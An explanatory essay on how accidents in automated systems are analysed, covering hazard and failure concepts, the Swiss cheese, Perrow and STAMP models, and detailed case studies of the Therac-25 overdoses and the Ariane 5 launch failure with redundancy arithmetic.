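# Accidents and Failures in Complex Autonomous Systems

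## How accidents in automated systems are explained

An automated system combines machines, software and people, and the machines or software make some of the decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as when to fire a thruster, how much radiation to deliver, or whether to brake. Accidents in such systems have killed hospital patients, airline passengers, soldiers and pedestrians, and destroyed spacecraft. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have tried to explain these accidents, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about what counts as an explanation.

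The disagreement matters because the explanation of an accident determines what people repair afterwards. If investigators blame a broken valve, the owner buys a better one. But investigators often find no broken component, or find one that explains very little of the accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that accidents in which every component works as designed are becoming more common and more important. Nobody seriously disputes that such accidents happen, but the trend is less certain because she bases it on industrial cases rather than a count.

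### Hazard, fault, failure, accident

Everyday speech mixes up the words hazard, fault, failure and accident, but a toaster can illustrate the differences. A *hazard* is a state of a system that, together with some condition of its surroundings, can lead to harm, as when the element glows and a curtain hangs close by. A *fault* is a defect in a component, program, design or configuration, such as a badly bent latch, and it may go unnoticed for years. A *failure* is the event in which a component or system stops doing what its specification requires, as when the latch sticks and the toast stays down. The *accident* is the kitchen fire. In *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*, Hatanaka quotes Leveson's more exact definition of an accident as an undesired and unplanned event, though possibly a foreseen one, that causes at least a specified level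 of loss.

Something fails only if it does not meet a requirement that someone has stated or assumed. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they worked as designed, but stopping in time required more than they were designed to do.

Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines it as freedom from *unacceptable* risk of injury or damage to health, as Qureshi notes in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (2008). Under that definition, someone must judge how much risk is acceptable. A system can easily be reliable without being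 safe, or safe without being reliable. A toaster that heats for exactly three minutes every morning for twenty years is very reliable, but it is unsafe under a curtain. One with a burnt-out element won't start a fire, even though it is unreliable.

*Engineering a Safer World* concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Operators who ignore a written procedure are unreliable by definition, but they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

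*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999, as an example of an *interaction accident*, one that arises from how components act on one another even if each meets its own specification. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals. The software engineers were working from information that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut the engines down and the craft fell. The legs had moved as expected for their design, and the software had followed its requirements.

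### Why specifications have gaps

Somebody should have written a better specification, but no specification covers everything its writers intended, and carelessness is only a small part of the reason.

Requirements start out incomplete. According to Leveson, most losses that involve software result from flawed requirements, either because the developers misunderstood or only partly understood the equipment or the software's job, or because the system entered a state that no rule covered. Requirements also conflict with each other. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. A designer has to decide which rule takes priority and how the door controller will detect an emergency, and each decision can leave another gap in the requirements.

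A design assumption that was true when it was made can become false as conditions change. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The restart procedure included warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which scientists had originally shown did not react with the catalyst pellets inside. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell installations, without an explosion.

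The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of components. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 components form 45 pairs and 100 components form 4,950. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 120 to 161,700, and these counts leave out the order and timing of events. Most pairs never affect each other, and good designers work to keep it that way. Dulac and colleagues point to air traffic control, where the designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. But designers can only separate components whose connection they have noticed. A new safeguard is also a component, so adding one to a system of 100 components creates 100 new pairs. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr make this point about barriers, procedures and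 backup equipment in *The complexity of failure* (2011).

### Chains of events

The oldest explanation, and the one most people use, compares an accident to a row of falling dominoes, an image from the industrial safety writer H. W. Heinrich. In this model, one event causes a second, which causes a third, until somebody gets hurt. Preventing any one event stops those that would have followed.

Explaining an accident as a chain of events works well in a simple physical case. Moisture reaches the wall of a pressure tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts, and fragments fly. An engineer can break the chain at several places, with a coating against moisture, thicker metal, a diaphragm that bursts before the wall does, or a mesh screen to catch the fragments. Lowering the pressure as the tank ages would also help, but the chain leaves out the reasons an owner might not do this, such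 as a shortage of money.

A chain of events has no natural beginning, so investigators working backwards from the loss have to stop somewhere. *Engineering a Safer World* lists the usual stopping places: an event of a familiar type, the first event that somebody could have corrected, the point where information runs out, or a cause that does not embarrass anyone important. Investigators also tend to stop at a human being, because it is hard to trace what led a person to act as they did.

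In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In the official chain of events, the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in that zone, which makes them look partly at fault. An independent account added that the American commander of the operation had earlier exempted helicopters from this requirement, to deal with a different danger, and that the pilots were following orders.

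Where investigators stop tracing causes can also contribute to later deaths. A China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed near Nagoya in the same month, killing 264 people. The design of the flight-control software contributed to the crash, and earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft had already led to a proposed modification. But nobody had labelled the software a "cause" of those incidents, so the notice to airlines only recommended the change. China Airlines decided to delay it until the computers next needed repair.

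### Reason's layers of defence

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, shifted attention from the triggering event to the protections that should have stopped it. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how Reason's "Swiss cheese model" developed over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer.

Reason's *Human error* (2000) compares the many layers of defence in a hazardous technology to slices of cheese. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others consist of people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice, that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm because the next layer covers it. Harm occurs when holes in many layers line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

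In Reason's model, the holes in a system's defences have two origins. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short. The operators at Chernobyl committed active failures when they switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions*, such as understaffing, an alarm that nobody trusts or instructions that nobody can follow, come from decisions by designers, builders, writers of procedures and managers. They may lie dormant for years, and the decisions behind them were not necessarily wrong at the time. Reason sees practical value in looking for latent conditions because an organisation can find and correct them before anyone gets hurt, whereas nobody can predict the exact form of the next active failure.

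Qureshi and Campbell (2009), in *Systemic Safety and Accident Modelling of Complex Socio-technical Systems*, object that Reason's Swiss cheese model still explains accidents as a linear chain of cause and effect and shows the organisation as static. The second objection applies more to the drawing of the model than to Reason's text, in which the holes move. Dekker and colleagues make a stronger version of it, arguing that a picture of lined-up holes cannot show how an organisation created them by relaxing its safeguards in small, reasonable steps over years.

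The Moerdijk explosion shows a different limit of Reason's model. As the pressure rose, liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level, and an automatic protection closed the outlet to the flare (the stack that burns off waste gas) to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose beyond what the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. The whole design of the protection can be called a hole in Reason's sense, but this strains the image, because the protection worked as designed and helped to cause the explosion by doing so.

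### Perrow's complexity and coupling

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, to study accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he used two dimensions to explain which kinds of system are prone to them.

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for components to affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected, so operators either cannot see the sequence of events or cannot make sense of it in time. *Tight coupling* means that the parts depend on each other so closely, with no slack between them, that a change in one quickly changes the others. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, look, and try something else. When interactive complexity and tight coupling are both high, small failures combine in unfamiliar ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, but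 many engineers reject this claim.

His theory explains how safety equipment can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups also fail when one mistake disables all of them. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason.

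Dulac and colleagues credit Perrow for his two dimensions, interactive complexity and tight coupling, but find two faults in his account. He treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, although a designer can also remove a hazard or simplify the system. He also assumes that accidents start from failures, which leaves out cases like Mars Polar Lander. One might add that the dimensions describe a type of system, not the course of an accident, so an investigator can use them to show that a plant was dangerous but not to explain why it exploded on a particular day.

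### Leveson's STAMP

Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A safe system stays within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and an accident happens when the system fails to enforce one of them. A broken part is one of several possible reasons for that failure.

The unit of analysis is a feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, has a *process model*, a representation of the equipment's state. A person's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be the values of a few variables. The controller uses the process model to choose a *control action*, such as opening a valve. The equipment responds, sensors return *feedback*, and the controller updates the process model and repeats the loop.

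A control loop can fail because its decision rule is bad or an actuator breaks. Missing, late or false feedback can also make the process model drift away from the real state. Mars Polar Lander's process model recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air, and shutting down the engines was the correct action given that model.

In Leveson's account of the Moerdijk accident, the operators heated a reactor that was already too hot because, in their process model, it was warming too slowly. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the control room displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators had not been trained to start up the plant, and they considered alarms and pressure swings normal during a restart. Everyone, including the designers, believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

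The managers and inspectors above the operators are also controllers with their own loops. Managers left the start-up instructions to operators who lacked the experience to write them, and no safety expert reviewed the instructions. Dutch inspectors mostly checked once a year that the right documents existed. The model's main advantage over the other three is that the same diagram covers a sensor, a shift worker and a ministry.

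To fill in the control loops in Leveson's model, an investigator must know what each controller believed and why, but accident reports seldom record this. Leveson concedes that some of management's reasons at Moerdijk can only be guessed at. Any loss also shows, in hindsight, that some control was inadequate, so no accident could count as evidence against the model. Its value therefore has to come from what analysts can find with it before an accident, and Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with older methods exist.

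### Slips, mistakes, violations

All four explanations involve people at some point, and researchers use the phrase "human error" more carefully than newspapers do. Reason's *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. Slips and lapses are failures of execution. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the person does something else, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting the handbrake. A *mistake* is a failure of planning, in which the person carries out a wrong plan as intended, as when a driver follows an out-of-date map into a river.

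A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule. Reason attributes violations to motivation rather than to how people process information, though the motive is often just to get the job done. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* also distinguishes routine violations, which are habitual and which colleagues tolerate, from exceptional ones, which colleagues do not tolerate. These categories call for different remedies. Retraining does little to prevent slips, since the person already knew what to do, but moving the pedals further apart might help. If everyone on a shift breaks the same rule, a manager should probably review the rule.

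People almost never follow written procedures exactly. Dulac and colleagues report that studies of operators, even in nuclear power plants, repeatedly find that they modify their instructions, and that the changes seem quite rational given the workload and time available. This gap between procedure and actual work goes unnoticed as long as things go well.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 because she had sailed with her bow doors open, and 193 people died. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the doors were closed, but he went up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable, as was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were shut. A sister ship had once crossed from Dover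 with her bow doors open and arrived without incident. Had the *Herald* done the same, the first officer's habit would still have seemed a sensible way to save a few minutes.

### Hindsight and the single cause

Two biases cause that difference in judgement. Once we know an outcome, *hindsight bias* makes it seem more foreseeable than it was. *Outcome bias* makes an act seem more blameworthy when its consequences are worse. The Moerdijk operators sound reckless if we say only that they ignored alarms and heated an overheating reactor. To judge them fairly, we have to set aside the explosion and ask what the instruments showed them, what they had been instructed to do, and how often such alarms had signalled no real problem.

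Dekker and colleagues cite Holden's analysis of American aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96% of these accidents in large part to the flight crew, and in 81% people were the only reported cause. These figures cannot show that pilots caused 96% of the accidents, because they record investigators' conclusions, which depend on where each investigator stopped looking for causes.

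Dekker and his co-authors think investigators are wrong to search for a single cause of an accident. They call this search Newtonian because it assumes that a broken whole must contain a broken part, that a large effect needs a large cause, and that a good enough investigator can work backwards to one true story. They give the example of Singapore Airlines flight SQ006, whose crew tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A critical taxiway light had burnt out, and an investigator could stop there. But Taiwan's dispute with China had kept it out of the United Nations aviation body whose rules govern airport lighting, so the causes go back to the Chinese civil war. The facts of the accident don't determine where to stop, so an investigator who picks out the "events" is constructing a story as well as uncovering one. They recommend that investigators collect several accounts from different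 positions in the system and keep them even where they conflict.

Taken too far, this view would leave a regulator with no changes to order. The paper rightly denies that any description is as good as any other. Whether ethylbenzene reacts with a given catalyst is a matter of fact, but the investigator determines whether the report ends with the chemistry, the operators, the test that nobody repeated, or the inspectors who checked the paperwork. The Nagoya crash suggests that in practice a longer list of causes is safer than a shorter one, since the notice to airlines treated the software change as optional because the word "cause" was missing.

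## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the effects. Investigators traced three of the overdoses to two software bugs. These bugs are only part of the explanation, although people usually attribute the case to a single cause. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), for example, counts it among the best-known "killer software bugs" in history.

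No authority held an official investigation of the accidents. Much of the later writing about them relies on Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), a reconstruction from lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how the manufacturer developed its software, so they had to infer most of it.

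### Two treatments from one beam

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25. The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For tumours near the skin, magnets swept the beam across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target that converted it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a beam flattener made them uniform. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

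A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments, and the computer rotated the right set into the path of the beam. In a third position, used with the beam off, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land.

The basic hazard of a machine like the Therac-25 is that the beam can run at X-ray current without the target and flattener in place, which sends a concentrated electron beam into the patient. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. Most estimates of the Therac-25 overdoses range from 8,000 to 25,000 rads, though to a small part of the body. The intense beam saturated the detectors that measured the dose and made them read low, so an operator who had just delivered a massive overdose saw an underdose on the screen.

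### The missing interlocks and the fault tree

AECL's earlier Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, offered the same two treatments. The companies had added a computer to a conventional machine for convenience and kept its *interlocks*, devices that block the beam unless the equipment is in a safe state. The Therac-20 also had separate circuits to monitor the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and replaced many of these protections with software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly from routines in the older machines.

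In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the new Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They correctly assumed that software does not wear out, but they also assumed that the computer would make mistakes only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. On this basis they gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of one in 250 million, without justifying either number.

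AECL's two figures look optimistic even as estimates of random hardware errors. The larger problem is that a design error is not random but produces the same wrong result whenever the right conditions occur, so its frequency depends on how often people create those conditions. If the eleven machines in use had given a million treatments by January 1987, which is probably a high estimate, six overdoses would be a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per treatment. That is about 1,500 times the larger of AECL's figures, if AECL meant it as a chance per treatment.

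### Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, 1985

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman at the Kennestone clinic in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during electron treatment near her collarbone. When she told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician said this was impossible. The clinic had disabled the printout of treatment data, so there was no paper record. About two weeks later, Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, saw a matching red patch on her back, as though a burn had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

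Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later its engineers told him it could not. The patient sued in November, but AECL did not investigate then either.

The second overdose took place in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July. The machine shut down after five seconds, and the screen showed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". After a pause, the milder of two kinds of shutdown, the operator could resume treatment by pressing P for "proceed". The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended treatment and required a full reset. The Hamilton operator kept pressing P, and the screen showed "no dose" each time, until the machine suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000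 rads. The patient died of her cancer in November, but if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

Operators routinely pressed P, and they had good reason to expect no harm from it. The machine stopped often, usually for causes unrelated to patient safety. At one clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. An operator at another clinic testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

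AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction but suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In *Medical Devices*, her later account of the case, Leveson suggests that this number may have come from the failure probability of such a switch, typically about 10⁻⁵. If an accident requires both a switch failure and some other, independent event, multiplying the two probabilities lowers the estimated risk by five orders of magnitude. But the calculation is relevant only if a switch caused the overdose, and AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think the software was a more likely cause than a switch.

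In September, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL also fit a position sensor independent of the computer. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for the same sensor in November. It also asked that dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing P. AECL did not fit the sensor at the time, and only reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

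In December a woman treated at Yakima, Washington, developed a burn on her hip in parallel stripes. The hospital staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern, but they did not. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff recorded "cause unknown". Their physicist later explained that they had relied on the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude. That figure was based on a guess about Hamilton, and the overdose went unrecognized partly because the staff trusted it.

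Hospitals also had few other ways to learn of each other's accidents. American rules required manufacturers and importers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to report anything until the law changed in 1990. According to *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year.

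### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth session after the removal of a tumour from his back. The center had already treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25. The operator, who was experienced and typed fast, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine paused the treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54".

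A sheet attached to the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered, so the operator pressed P to proceed with the treatment.

The patient felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second dose struck his arm, and he pounded on the door. The operator, outside the shielded room, could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

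Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says that AECL staff also told him they knew of no overexposures, although AECL knew about the Hamilton accident. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an outside engineering firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April.

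Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. The machine made a loud noise, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54". He told her his face felt like "fire", and he died on 1 May.

This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated her keystrokes until Malfunction 54 appeared, and found that the error depended on the speed of the correction. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. AECL's engineer again reported that he could not reproduce the error, but he succeeded after Hager told him to type faster.

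### The timing fault

The Therac-25 ran several routines side by side, and they passed information to each other through shared variables. From AECL's description to the FDA, which leaves some questions open, Leveson and Turner reconstructed how the correction went wrong:

1. The operator types "x". A set-up routine looks up the beam settings for X-ray treatment and starts to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
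2. Meanwhile the operator reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the program marks data entry as complete.
3. She moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom before the eight seconds are over.
4. A separate routine reads the new entry and rotates the turntable to the electron position, which takes the X-ray target out of the beam.
5. The set-up routine checks for edits only during the first of several short delays while the magnets are being set. It misses this edit, finds data entry marked as complete, and hands over to the next phase with the X-ray settings still loaded.

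The machine was now ready to fire a beam at X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons, while the screen displayed the corrected prescription. The software apparently did not check the beam current against the turntable position.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. Race conditions are hard to find by testing, because a tester who types at an ordinary pace may never trigger one. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. After early operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, AECL made entry faster by letting them press return to copy existing values.

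After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, checked the older Therac-20 for the same fault and found it. His machine was used for teaching, and whenever a new class of students started, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, up to three times a week. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections triggered the fault. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault had been a nuisance for years without injuring anyone.

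### The counter that returned to zero

As a first remedy, AECL told users in a letter on 15 April 1986 to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May, the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of corrections. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts of the plan the following January, while clinics continued to treat patients with the machine.

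On 17 January 1987 a man at Yakima was due to receive a total of 86 rads, including two small exposures to check his position on film. After these, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The screen showed "beam ready". The operator turned the beam on, the machine paused without displaying a dose, and he pressed P. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. AECL's measurements suggested that he had received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He had terminal cancer, but died in April from complications related to the overdose.

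The cause was a second race condition, this one unrelated to typing speed. While the machine waited for the operator to finish, a routine ran several hundred times in a typical set-up, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and no target. AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

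### Was it a software bug?

If a software bug can ever adequately explain an accident, it should do so here. Leveson and Turner call the case unusual because it involved coding errors, and not just flawed requirements like those of Mars Polar Lander. Without the two coding errors, the Tyler patients and the last Yakima patient would have received their prescribed doses.

The Therac-20 comes close to a controlled comparison. It had the same editing fault but injured nobody, and the relevant difference was that it had independent protective circuits. The Therac-25's two known faults were separate coding errors, both race conditions, but a single safeguard could have limited the harm from both. The final corrections of July 1987 included a hardware circuit that cut the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. AECL's quality assurance manager said that changes planned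 after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented the second Yakima accident. Nobody knows which error caused the first three overdoses, so attributing them to software bugs is partly a guess.

The coding faults also do not explain why there were six accidents instead of one or two. Before the first overdose at Tyler, AECL had received Still's question in June 1985, a report of an apparent radiation injury in July, a lawsuit in November and a letter from Yakima in January 1986. A serious investigation might not have found the timing fault, given how much trouble AECL's engineers had even after Hager had reproduced it. The position sensor recommended after Hamilton would probably have stopped the last accident, but perhaps not the two at Tyler, where the turntable had moved to the position that the corrected prescription required. But AECL could have warned all clinics,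 without diagnosing the fault, that the machine had apparently burned a patient while displaying "no dose", and the operator at Tyler might then have hesitated before pressing P.

Leveson adds that the software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL took this record as proof of safety. The FDA eventually relied on added hardware and software protections instead. Its official Ed Miller wrote in 1987 that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident these protections would prevent catastrophic results. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's *The Therac-25* found that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

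## Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter, 1996 and 1999

Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, less than a minute after launch, and NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, as the spacecraft arrived at Mars. Both losses came from *integration faults* rather than broken parts. Integration faults are mismatches between components, or between the organisations that supply or run them, that appear only when these are joined. Unlike the Therac-25, Ariane 5 had a complete backup for the unit that failed, but the backup failed before the main unit did.

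### Ariane 5's first flight

To steer, Ariane 5 used an inertial reference system, which sensed rotation and acceleration and calculated from them which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The rocket's main computer used these figures to swivel the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over immediately.

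The units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, and their software included a function that aligned them before launch. This function finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, assuming that the rocket is standing still. Its results are meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. The designers wanted launch teams to be able to stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The function ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

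The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to one of the function's internal results, the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The conversion produced an error, and the backup unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

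The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending diagnostic data about its own failure, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then that of the main engine, to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed. If the units had kept working for another ten seconds or so, the alignment function would have stopped by itself.

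The technical evidence for this account is unusually good. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the error from the units' memory. Simulations with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

### The unprotected conversion

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding a few instructions to handle values that are too large. The unit's developers checked every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. But protection takes processing time, and they had set a maximum load of 80% of the computer's capacity. They protected four of the variables and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

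This choice was defensible on Ariane 4, where the horizontal bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. A check would have used up time on a busy computer without ever catching anything. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. Several project partners had made the decision jointly, but the source code did not directly explain it, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble noticing that the software depended on Ariane 4's flight path.

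Engineers could have exposed the problem on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and feeding it artificial acceleration signals that matched the predicted flight. Nobody ran this test with Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. The Board does not give a reason for this agreement.

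The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight. It had planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. The engineers gave four reasons, among them that the units had already passed their own tests and that the artificial signals would be too imprecise to check navigation accuracy. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had given up too much for precision, since even an imprecise test with the real units would have shown whether they kept working.

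### Reused software

The Board presumed that the project had left the alignment function alone because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Leveson agrees in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that this is a sound general rule, since programmers often introduce errors when they change a program, especially someone else's. Even a change that works as intended can alter how an existing feature behaves, as later happened with Waymo's driverless cars and school buses. But software that nobody has changed can still behave differently if its inputs are different.

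Leveson goes further and argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. She adds that reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system. The first claim seems too strong. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about any part of the program whose inputs stayed in the same range, but nobody had established which parts those were. She supports the second claim with an argument and a handful of accidents, but does not compare accident rates. Her practical recommendation, which depends on neither claim, is that engineers list a program's assumptions about its surroundings and check each one against the new system before reusing it. The Board recommended the same for all of Ariane 5's flight software.

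### How much a backup helps

Ariane 5 carried two guidance units because hardware fails at random. Suppose that each unit fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same flight is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that disables the other unit too, such as a power surge or a manufacturing defect in both. These common-cause failures happen on 1 flight in 10,000, and each one is a double failure. The remaining failures are still independent and add less than one in a million:

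(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1/10,000.

The backup now reduces the risk by a factor of about 10 instead of 1,000. The table shows the result for other shares.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both units fail on one flight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding more units of the same kind hardly helps. The chance of losing all three units would be one in a billion if they failed independently, but if a tenth of failures disable every unit, the chance stays at about 1 in 10,000. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause helps more.

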